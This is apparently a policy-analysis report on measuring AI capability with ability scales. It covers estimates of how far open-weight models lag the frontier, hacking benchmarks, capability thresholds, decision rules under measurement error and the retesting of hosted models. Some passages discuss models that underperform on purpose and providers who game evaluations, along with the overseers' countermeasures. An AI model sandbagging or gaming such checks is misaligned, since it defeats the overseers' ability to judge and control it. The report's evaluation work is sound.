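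| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

On six of the nine benchmarks, DeepSeek beats Opus 4.6 or trails it by no more than five points. It trails by 14 to 17 points on the other three, none of which DeepSeek included in its own report. Two of those three are not public. PortBench, which CAISI built, tests whether a model can rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from a set that only a few outside parties may have seen. The third, CTF-Archive-Diamond, consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges.

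Leaked questions could explain this pattern, because DeepSeek does worst where it had the least chance to train on the test. But DeepSeek may also be better at science and mathematics than at hacking and long programming jobs, and the results don't show which explanation is right. CAISI committed to the suite in advance, which rules out the possibility that it picked the tests after seeing which models did badly on them. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly.

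DeepSeek's hacking score deserves extra caution because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and used the response model to estimate the results of the rest. Such an estimate is reasonable if the response model fits, but it can't also be evidence that the response model fits.

### What the domain weights do

CAISI's version of SWE-Bench Verified has 489 tasks and OTIS-AIME-2025 has 30, so an ordinary fit would give the programming benchmark about 16 times as much weight. CAISI instead gave the five domains equal weight, and gave equal weight to the benchmarks within each domain.

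That choice affects the size of DeepSeek's deficit. In a plain average over the nine current benchmarks, Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek by 4.8 percentage points. If each domain counts equally, it leads by 7.7, because ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond each make up a whole domain here, while three mathematics benchmarks have to share one. (The actual fit also includes older benchmarks, which connect the newer models to earlier ones.)

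Mathematics also counts for less than its nominal one-fifth weight. A weight multiplies the information in an answer, and a question that a model passes 97% of the time carries about an eighth as much information as one it passes half the time. The benchmarks with middling scores therefore have most of the influence on the estimate, and DeepSeek did badly on those. Equal weights are a sensible default for a general scale, but they are still a decision about what matters. A buyer who wants a model for scientific questions could reasonably choose different weights and would find a smaller gap.

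Weights also complicate the stated error, because the usual formula assumes every answer counts once. If 30 mathematics problems count as much as several hundred programming tasks, chance results on those 30 have more effect on the estimate. CAISI does not explain in its reports how it calculates its intervals, or how it fits partial scores, such as the share of hidden checks a program passes in PortBench, into a formula designed for pass-or-fail results.

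### From points to months

CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and fits one straight line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag. In the May report it was roughly eight months, which agrees with the direct match between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.

Dividing an error in ability by the pace of progress converts it to an error in time. If GPT-5 was at about 800 points in August 2025, the frontier gained 460 points by the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about 54 a month. DeepSeek's interval of ± 28 points therefore equals about half a month either way. The American line also has an error, and if its height at the relevant date is uncertain by ± 50 points, the combined interval is about one month either way.

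Progress was also far from steady. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 999, so scores rose by about 33 points a month from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and by over 100 a month from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5. The same 28 points equal more than three weeks of progress at the slower pace and about one week at the faster pace. CAISI gives no interval for its estimate of about eight months, so the word "about" is the only indication of this uncertainty.

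According to CAISI's July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, the lines include only models that beat every earlier one from the same country. They cover the period since OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason at length before answering. The shaded band around each line contains the straight lines that are plausible at the 95% level. It does not show how far an individual model may fall from the line, so it is unsuitable for predicting the next release.

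A lag also depends on the date it is counted to. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a commercial index to find the first proprietary model that had reached each open-weight model's score. The lag for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when counted to November 4, the day its weights came out, and 93 days when counted to December 3, although no score had changed. He also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

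Measuring an open-weight model's lag behind the frontier in months helps show how long defenders have to prepare before a capability spreads, but it is a poor measure of the gap in ability. If the frontier speeds up, the model can fall further behind in points while its lag in months stays the same.

### GLM-5.2 and a different set of benchmarks

The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it was about six months behind. On a separate scale that CAISI fitted for hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight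 model for coding but found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The reported overall lag fell from eight months in May to six in July, but some of that difference may come from a change of tests. The July fit covered 35 models but only 15 benchmarks. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points, and added ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Scoring DeepSeek V4 Pro on the July scale and reporting its lag there would have shown whether the overall lag had shrunk.

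CAISI was more careful about test conditions. It downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers, which also kept the models' developers from seeing its private tasks. It used the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that compression had not made the model much worse. All models used the same basic scaffold, with a modified version for ExploitBench. Each output token counted in full toward the token budgets, each new input token counted as 25% of a token, and each repeated input token counted as 2%.

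CAISI turned off the American models' outer filters for the capability tests so that refusals would not be mistaken for inability. The models still had their trained tendency to refuse, and CAISI did not test any versions with that tendency removed.

Even so, scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5% to 10% lower without the Z.ai prompt that CAISI used to request an explanation, an exact answer and a stated confidence. That is a large drop for a model near the top of a benchmark, where a fall from 97% to 90% equals 1.3 logits, or about 220 points, if all the questions are equally hard. The effect on the overall estimate would be much smaller, since mathematics is only one domain.

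### An estimate from 41 tasks

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, a week after the model and four days before the planned release of its weights. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of the way the model was hosted. Kimi K3's position on the hacking scale is based only on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, while the other models' positions are based on more tasks and more kinds of hacking.

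The institutes point out that Kimi K3 has a wider interval for this reason. If each task were one question marked right or wrong, 41 tasks could supply at most 10.25 units of information. The standard error would then be at least 0.31 logits, or 54 points. The 95% interval would be at least ±106 points, almost four times as wide as DeepSeek's interval on the overall scale. Partial credit could narrow the interval somewhat.

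All 41 tasks concern flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the uncertainty intervals do not account for this narrow focus. A model that is unusually good or bad at attacking browsers would get a misleading estimate of its general hacking ability, however many such tasks it attempted.

The average score also doesn't show whether a model completed an attack, because ExploitBench gives credit for steps such as making the program crash or reading its memory. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious step, running code of the attacker's choice. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. An overseer worried about complete attacks would learn more from those counts than from a model's position on the scale.

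GLM-5.2's 24% is slightly higher than the 21.4% in CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier. Chance could just about explain the gap if both figures have the standard error of 0.9 points that CAISI gave for the earlier one. A change in the set-up could also explain it.

The institutes also ran Kimi K3 through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The models ranked in the same order on ExploitBench, which gives some reassurance about an estimate from a single benchmark.

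### Other estimates of the open-weight gap

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that these models are 4 to 7 months behind in hacking. It compares success rates directly, without an ability scale. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them than short tasks.

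DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind the frontier on the short tasks. On "The Last Ones" it scored below Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier. Its lag there was therefore probably longer than the headline range. UK AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, since it did not tune the tests for their best performance.

A month earlier, Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, had put the gap at 5 to 7 months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This comparison is the best evidence that the gap narrowed, because the institute made both measurements and chose the 70 tasks so that it could compare results over time.

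Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind in hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases this estimate on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and on a hacking version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI built this version from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can construct exploits.

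The larger number does not necessarily mean that open-weight models fell further behind after July. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3 is early 2026, close to the date of the models that GLM-5.2 had matched on the short tasks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 followed in April and brought two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI has seen. The estimates are consistent with open-weight models having caught up with the February frontier but not the April one. The use of different tests could also produce this pattern.

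For general capability, Epoch AI found that the leading open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, or 8 index points, from January to May 2026. The interval around a single model's score can be wider than that gap. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. But most models' intervals extend further above the score than below it, in much the same way. This suggests that the scores share part of their error, and shared errors cancel when one model is compared with another.

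| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several domains, without abstract reasoning | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
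| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Commercial general index | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

CAISI and UK AISI both found a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 using largely different hacking tasks, which is the clearest agreement between the estimates. The clearest disagreement is on general capability in the spring of 2026, where CAISI's figure is twice Epoch's. CAISI's private tests and domain weights probably explain part of the difference, and Epoch's figure is an average over several models. Anyone who quotes a lag should therefore name the model, the subject and the date.

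### What the estimates have been used to decide

None of these assessments includes a capability threshold or a recommendation to restrict a model. CAISI says its GLM-5.2 report is meant to assess the model and compare it with earlier American and Chinese ones. The score helped with one small judgment in the DeepSeek report, where CAISI compared DeepSeek's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar measured ability, and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

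Government purchasing may become a more practical use for ability estimates. NIST lists an agreement for the centre to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI before procurement. A minimum score would be easy to write into a contract, but the agreement is about evaluation in general, and a purchaser also has to consider price and security.

The White House's voluntary framework is the obvious place for a threshold on hacking ability. But it reportedly leaves out open models, a gap also noted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Open models have the most detailed public ability estimates.

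Timing also limits what the estimates could decide. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the weights came out, too late for anyone to recall them. Its test of Kimi K3 came four days before the planned release of the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai chose to do this without any government threshold requiring it.

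## Setting a threshold and deciding under measurement error

A model with an ability of 2 on a hacking scale has an even chance of solving questions of difficulty 2. Somebody has to connect that ability to a harm before an overseer can use it to judge whether the model is dangerous. This is why *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that capability thresholds correspond closely to specific threats. One threshold it suggests for hacking is the ability to write malicious code and spread through a network without being detected by standard security products.

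*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides models into separate groups. If the threshold is 2, a model at 1.99 is about as dangerous as one at 2.01, so an overseer needs to justify the threshold's rough position more than its exact value.

### Where a threshold gets its meaning

Professional exams have the same problem and usually solve it by asking experts. In the Angoff method, each expert imagines a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass, and estimates that person's chance of answering each question correctly. The sum of these chances is the pass mark. For AI, the borderline candidate would be the weakest model that counts as dangerous under the policy. Suppose a panel expects that model to solve seven of ten questions of difficulty 1 and five of ten questions of difficulty 2. The threshold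 is then the ability at which the Rasch formula gives an expected score of 12, which is about 1.93.

In the bookmark method, experts get the questions in order from easiest to hardest and mark the last one that the borderline candidate would probably get right. Somebody has to decide what probability counts as "probably". *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2018) used 67%, while *Comparison of the validity of bookmark and Angoff standard setting methods* (Yousefi Afrashteh, 2021) used 50%. Under the Rasch model, the 67% rule gives a threshold 0.7 logits higher than the 50% rule, unless the experts place the bookmark earlier to compensate.

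The threshold also depends on the method used to set it. Park and colleagues had six professors set pass marks for one 250-question exam. The Angoff method gave a pass mark of 71%, which would have failed 37% of candidates, while the bookmark method gave 64%, which would have failed 23%. If all the questions were equally hard, the two pass marks would be 0.3 logits apart. The professors also stated the range of pass marks and failure rates they would accept, and the Angoff result fell outside it. An overseer could use a similar check by asking a panel how many existing models a threshold may reasonably catch.

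Both methods assume that experts can predict how a borderline candidate will do. Examiners have taught hundreds of students, but few people have comparable experience with dangerous AI models, which may fail questions that people find easy. Showing the panel how models of different abilities answered the questions would help.

An overseer can instead set the threshold at the ability of a known model, such as the strongest open-weight model that has been public for a year without a visible rise in serious attacks. This assumes that such attacks would have become known and that the new model has a similar mix of abilities. If evaluators test both models in the same round, errors common to that round cancel out in the comparison. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends using a reference model to check the test itself. If evaluators often fail to elicit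 harmful output from a model that certainly has the capability, their failure with a new model is only weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments on whether models help people do something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use frontier models as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. When all the tasks were pooled, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as high with models, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

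Models of about the same generation helped much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks, and the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A threshold based on those tasks would have overstated how much the models could help a beginner in the laboratory. Neither result applies to the far more capable models of late 2026.

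Such experiments assume that volunteers resemble real attackers. Researchers would also need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. And each experiment marks only one region of the scale.

Calibrating a realistic task takes fewer resources. If a simulated attack has a difficulty of 2, a model with an ability of 2 completes it half of the time. Using that difficulty as the threshold assumes that success in the simulation carries over to real targets, and it ignores repeated attempts. A model with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance of completing the attack on each attempt, but a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A threshold set at a 50% chance of success per attempt may therefore be too high.

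### Weighing the two possible mistakes

Suppose the threshold is 2.0 and a model has an estimated ability of 1.7 with a standard error of 0.2. The estimate is 1.5 standard errors below the threshold, so the chance that the model's true ability is above it is about 7%, if the test is the only evidence.

Whether 7% is acceptable depends on what each mistake would cost. Let the release of a dangerous model cost 20 times as much as the needless restriction of a safe one, and let p be the chance that the model is above the threshold. Releasing it then has an expected cost of 20p, and restricting it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Restriction is cheaper whenever

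p > 1/(1 + 20) ≈ 4.8%.

At 7%, the overseer should restrict the model. Kaur derives this rule for AI evaluations, and *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives an equivalent one for industry.

The overseer could also ask for a longer test. Four times as many questions would halve the standard error to 0.1. If the estimate stayed at 1.7, the chance that the model is over the threshold would fall to about 0.1%. That would justify release on this ground, though weak safeguards could still be a reason to hold the model back. The estimate will probably change, but judging by the first test, there is about a 78% chance that the longer test will permit release. A few hundred more questions are clearly worth asking if a needless restriction would keep a useful model off the market for months.

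This calculation can be reduced to a simple rule: release the model only if its estimate is below the threshold by at least a stated safety margin. The margin depends on the cost ratio and the standard error.

| A missed dangerous model costs | Restrict if the chance of being over exceeds | Margin with a standard error of 0.2 | Margin with a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times as much | 17% | 0.19 | 0.10 |
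| 20 times as much | 4.8% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 100 times as much | 1.0% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.1% | 0.62 | 0.31 |

With a ratio of 20 and a standard error of 0.2, the model has to score below 1.67, so an estimate of 1.7 is slightly too high. Nobody can calculate the cost ratio exactly, but the margin is not very sensitive to it. Raising the ratio from 20 to 100 adds only 0.14 logits to the larger margin. Providers also have a reason to cooperate with longer tests, because these reduce the standard error and therefore the margin.

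### Stopping once the answer is clear

A fixed test uses as many questions on a model far below the threshold as on one close to it. A sequential test stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to decide whether the model is above or below the threshold. The standard version, the sequential probability ratio test, compares how well two ability levels, one just below the threshold and one just above it, explain the answers so far. The gap between them is the indifference region, where the overseer accepts either decision.

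Suppose the threshold is 2.0, the two abilities are 1.7 and 2.3, and every question has a difficulty of 2.0. Under the Rasch model, each right answer multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of 2.3 by 1.35, and each wrong answer divides it by 1.35. To keep the error rate at or below 2.5% at either ability, the evaluator continues until the ratio reaches 39 or 1/39. This happens when the model has 13 more right answers than wrong ones, or 13 more wrong than right.

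| True ability | Average number of questions before stopping |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17 |
| 1.0 | 28 |
| 1.7 or 2.3 | 84 |
| 2.0 | 169 |

A fixed test with the same error rate at 1.7 and 2.3 would need about 190 questions for every model. If missing a dangerous model is the worse mistake, the evaluator can require more evidence for release than for restriction. For example, if the evaluator accepts a 1% chance of passing a model at 2.3 and a 10% chance of restricting one at 1.7, testing stops with release at 15 more wrong answers than right, or with restriction at 8 more right answers than wrong.

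Thompson (2011), in *Termination Criteria for Computerized Classification Testing*, simulated 10,000 candidates for a pass-or-fail exam. Sequential tests classified 95.7% correctly with an average of 39 questions, while a fixed 200-question test classified 96.1% correctly. He capped the sequential tests at 200 questions because a candidate exactly at the pass mark might otherwise exhaust the question bank. Sequential tests will save fewer questions on AI models if the models overseers test tend to be close to the threshold. They also need many questions near the threshold, which uses up the most valuable part of a secret bank.

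If an evaluator checks an ordinary test with a 5% error rate after each of ten equal batches and stops as soon as the result is significant, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. *CELEUS* (2026) avoids this with a running measure of evidence called an e-process. If a model's true ability is below the threshold, the chance that this measure ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks it.

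A different kind of rule stops testing when the estimate is precise, whether or not it is near a threshold. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes one developed at the UK AI Security Institute. In evaluations planned to run each of about 200 questions ten times, it cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% without changing the overall conclusions. When the success rate seems to be below 1%, the rule requires much more precision before stopping, because even a rare success can reveal a dangerous capability. The main experiment did not test this safeguard, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time.

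### The errors a regulator should publish

Providers and the public should be able to see how often a rule leads to a wrong decision. The following table shows this for the safety margin with a cost ratio of 20.

| True ability | Chance of restriction, standard error 0.2 | Chance of restriction, standard error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20% | under 0.1% |
| 1.7 | 57% | 9% |
| 1.9 | 88% | 75% |
| 2.0 | 95% | 95% |
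| 2.2 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

The longer test mainly reduces the chance of holding back a safe model, because the margin already keeps the chance of releasing a model at the threshold to 5%. These figures assume that the scale is right, so a regulator should also compare its decisions with outside evidence. Yousefi Afrashteh did this for 190 laboratory graduates, using their employers' ratings. The bookmark pass mark passed 96% of those whom employers rated acceptable (the sensitivity) and failed 92% of the rest (the specificity). The Angoff pass mark had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 86%. For AI, the outside evidence could come from uplift experiments or a much longer set of realistic tasks.

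How far to trust a particular decision depends on how common dangerous models are, as well as on the test's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 10 of 200 models are truly above the threshold and both rates are 90%. The test flags 9 of the 10, but it also flags 19 of the 190 safe models, so about a third of the flagged models are dangerous. Of the 172 models it clears, 171 are safe. A regulator should publish both shares, known as predictive values, with its assumption about how common dangerous models are.

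The developer should also publish the cost ratio and how it set the threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those ranges before or after the test. The timing matters because a developer that chooses the threshold after the test can pick one that supports whatever decision it prefers.

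### How well training compute predicts ability

Since most laws use training compute to decide which models they cover, it matters how well compute predicts ability. Truong and colleagues fitted a line to 67 models whose compute they could find:

θ = κ₀ + κ₁ log C

Here C is training compute, and κ₀ and κ₁ are constants estimated from the answers. They fitted the line to 80% of the models. It predicted the remaining models' answers to held-out questions with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.84 on the data used for fitting. They concluded that compute predicts ability reliably, but a high AUC is again weak evidence that the ability estimates are accurate. To use compute in place of a test, an overseer needs to know how large the error in predicted ability is.

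Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, provide the figures for a rough estimate. They studied the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.79. But even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much from their compute as those at the 10th percentile would have got from 41 times as much. That is a gap of 1.3 logits, or a standard deviation of about 0.5 if the differences follow a normal distribution. A test of only 16 questions, each with an even chance of success, has the same error. (The comparison is approximate, because the log-odds of a benchmark score are not quite the same as Rasch logits.)

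Compute explained 32% of the variation among all the models, while Mertens and colleagues estimate that its share at the frontier was 80% to 90%. The higher figure comes from breaking down the scores of Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models at the start and end of the period. It shows that compute drove most of the rise in record scores, but an overseer cannot necessarily use compute to tell which of two current frontier models is more able.

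A fixed compute threshold goes out of date quickly. In the same data, advances shared across the field made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024, a gain of about 0.7 logits. The compute needed to reach one low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

These data end in March 2025, and outsiders will struggle to update them. In Costa's audited sample, training compute was missing for 19 of 27 closed models, including all of those from 2026. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing compute-threshold regime imposes a duty based on inference, the computation a model uses while answering, and recommends using training compute only to pre-screen models.

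The overseer can still improve a decision by predicting a model's ability from its compute and combining that prediction with the test result. Suppose the model with an estimate of 1.7 and a standard error of 0.2 has a predicted ability of 1.0, give or take 0.5. The combined chance that it is over the threshold is 1.6%, and the overseer can release it. If the predicted ability is 2.5 instead, the chance is 15%. A test result far below the prediction should also prompt evaluators to check whether they used poor tools or the model was failing on purpose. The overseer has to set the prediction method beforehand, because otherwise either side could choose one that favors the decision it wants.

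### False precision

A figure such as a 7% chance of being over the threshold arguably looks more exact than it is, because the standard error of 0.2 covers only chance variation in the model's answers. Adding the error of 0.12 from linking test rounds with 20 anchor questions raises the chance to about 10%. If people will use the model in a scaffold it was not tested in, the chance is 31%, given the error of 0.57 estimated from Terminal-Bench. Using four times as many questions reduces that only to 30%.

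The remedy is to base the margin on the total error, which also helps the evaluator decide what to do next. In the linking example, a longer test would bring the chance down to 2.7%, low enough for release. In the scaffold example, the evaluator should test the other scaffold instead. Informal judgment is subject to the same errors but gives no estimate of their size.

### Teaching to the test

Once a threshold has consequences, providers have a reason to make models score just below it. They could train a model to fail the test's questions without removing the underlying ability. They could also submit many slightly different versions and release whichever one passes. Under the example rule, a model exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing one test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests.

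Overseers can count every attempt and combine the results of near-identical versions. They can draw fresh questions from a secret bank and fine-tune the model on related tasks to bring out abilities it may be hiding. An unusually large number of models scoring just below the threshold is also a warning sign. These measures don't remove the incentive to game the test, so passing it should never protect a provider from further investigation.

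### Dangers that the scale misses

Domain tests can catch dangers that a general scale averages away, but even a domain scale can miss a rare but serious ability. Kaur calculates that a model which produces a harmful output once in 10,000 prompts has a 95% chance of producing none in a test of 520 prompts. If that test finds no harmful outputs, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.57%, and only for prompts like those in the test.

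Enlarging a benchmark soon becomes impractical. If a dangerous release is 100 times as bad as a delay, and the evaluator starts from even odds, Kaur's rule requires about 92,000 clean prompts to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from half that rate. Skilled attackers who adapt to the model can give much stronger evidence if they would usually succeed against a dangerous model and usually fail against a safe one. If evaluators reproduce a dangerous capability directly, that finding should override a low ability estimate.

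### When a threshold should only trigger a closer look

An ability estimate above a threshold can be enough to justify a restriction when outside evidence links the threshold to harm, the test conditions match real use and the total error is small. Few current ability scales come close to meeting these conditions. Until they do, a high estimate should normally lead to further tests, especially if most flagged models would turn out to be safe.

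Overseers can allow for measurement error by using two cut-offs. With a threshold of 2.0 and a margin of 0.33 on each side, a model below 1.67 passes this check and a model above 2.33 faces restrictions. A model in between gets a longer test, a trial in stronger scaffolds or an assessment by domain experts. A hosted model already in use can often stay available with extra monitoring during this further evaluation, because the provider can still withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model should withhold the weights until the evaluation is finished.

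## Retesting hosted models and telling real change from noise

An overseer who lets a hosted model stay in use under monitoring has to retest it from time to time and decide whether a different result means the model has changed. Two tests of an unchanged model will rarely give the same estimate, because each has its own random error.

### The error of a difference

If the errors of the two tests are independent, the standard error of the change in ability is

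SE(θ₂ − θ₁) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

If each round uses 40 questions that the model has an even chance of answering correctly, each ability estimate has a standard error of 0.32 logits, and the difference between two rounds has a standard error of 0.45. In 95% of comparisons, an unchanged model will show a difference of less than 1.96 × 0.45 = 0.88 logits in either direction. A shift therefore has to be about 0.9 logits or more to stand out from the noise. An increase of 0.9 logits would raise the chance of success on a question from 50% to 71%. With 40 questions less well matched to the model's ability, the shift would have to be larger still.

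A smaller observed shift doesn't show that the model is unchanged. If the estimate rises by 0.6, the 95% interval for the true change runs from −0.3 to 1.5, so the model may be no better than before or more than a logit better.

Even a real shift of 0.9 logits would pass the 95% limit only about half the time, because chance makes the observed shift too small as often as too large. Statisticians usually plan for an 80% chance of detection (the power of the test). For a real shift of δ logits, this takes about

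n = 8 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 63/δ²

questions per round. The 8 is there because each round adds a variance of 4/n.

| Real shift (logits) | Questions in each of two equal rounds | Questions in the new round if the old ability is known almost exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 63 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 125 |
| 0.3 | 700 | 350 |
| 0.1 | 6,300 | 3,100 |

The last column gives a good reason to test a model very thoroughly at launch. The evaluator runs that test only once, and every later comparison then needs half as many questions.

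Asking each version the same questions can reduce the number needed even further. Versions of one model often share strengths and weaknesses, so their answers may differ on far fewer questions than independent answers would. A shift of 0.3 logits, centered on a 50% chance of a correct answer, raises that chance by 7.5 percentage points. If 20% of the answers changed between versions, evaluators could detect that rise with about 270 repeated questions. The repeated questions may have leaked to the provider, so evaluators should mix in new ones and check that any gain appears on both.

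Errors in the scale add to the noise. If evaluators recalibrate between rounds and link the scales with 20 anchor questions, the chance of detecting a 0.3-logit shift with 700 questions falls from 80% to 46%, given the linking error of 0.12 from the earlier example.

### The GPT-3.5 series

Truong and colleagues give an early example of this kind of monitoring. They used AIR-Bench to estimate the safety ability of four dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model that is now obsolete. They took version 0125 to be from January 2023 and concluded that the model's safety improved until June of that year and then declined.

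The version numbers give a month and day but no year. OpenAI announced version 0125 in January 2024, and 0301, from March 2023, was the first of the four. The right order gives a different history:

| Version | Date | Safety ability | Change from the version before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0301 | March 2023 | 0.79 | |
| 0613 | June 2023 | 0.99 | +0.20 |
| 1106 | November 2023 | 0.02 | −0.97 |
| 0125 | January 2024 | −0.63 | −0.65 |

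After a small rise, safety ability fell twice in a row, by 1.62 logits in total. This cut the odds of a safe response to any given request to about a fifth of what they had been. An overseer with the wrong date would have thought that the worst version was the oldest and that OpenAI had long since replaced it, when it was the newest.

Truong and colleagues report these four estimates without standard errors. If each version were tested on 40 questions, each with an even chance of a safe response, only the drop of 0.97 would be distinguishable from noise. With 400 questions per version, both drops would be distinguishable, but the rise of 0.20 would not. A rise of that size would need about 770 questions per version to reach the 95% limit.

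The decline may also reflect the trade-off described earlier, if the model became less strict with harmless requests as well as harmful ones. An overseer who had seen the decline in November 2023 would have had good reason to test the model on both kinds of request before deciding that the update had made it less safe.

### When to retest

An overseer can test on fixed dates, after each change the provider declares, or continuously in small amounts. The laws and company policies described earlier mostly rely on the first two.

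Fixed test dates are easy to plan and enforce, but a change made the day after a quarterly test can go unnoticed for three months. Testing after a declared change avoids that delay and uses the questions where they are most useful, but it depends on the provider declaring the change.

Continuous testing adds up evidence from many small tests. Suppose a thorough launch test has established a model's ability, and each week the evaluator asks 20 new questions that the launch version had an even chance of answering correctly. If the model's ability has risen by 0.5 logits, that chance becomes 62%. A right answer is 1.24 times as likely as it would be without the rise, and a wrong answer 0.76 times as likely. The evaluator keeps a running product of these ratios, one for each answer, and resets it to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that a long stable period doesn't hide a later change. Engineers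 call this a cumulative sum test and use it to monitor factories.

If the evaluator raises an alarm when the product reaches 250, an unchanged model will cause a false alarm about once in ten years. The 1,040 questions used each year could instead be split into four quarterly tests of 260. The table compares the two plans at the same rate of false alarms, assuming the launch ability is known exactly.

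| Real rise (logits) | Average delay with quarterly tests | Average delay with weekly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 0.5 | 7 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 1.5 | 6 to 7 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks |

Weekly tests find large changes much sooner than quarterly tests, but they are no better at finding small ones. All 260 questions in a quarterly test come after the change, while evidence from weekly tests has to build up over several rounds. The choice therefore depends on whether the overseer worries more about a sudden jump or a modest improvement.

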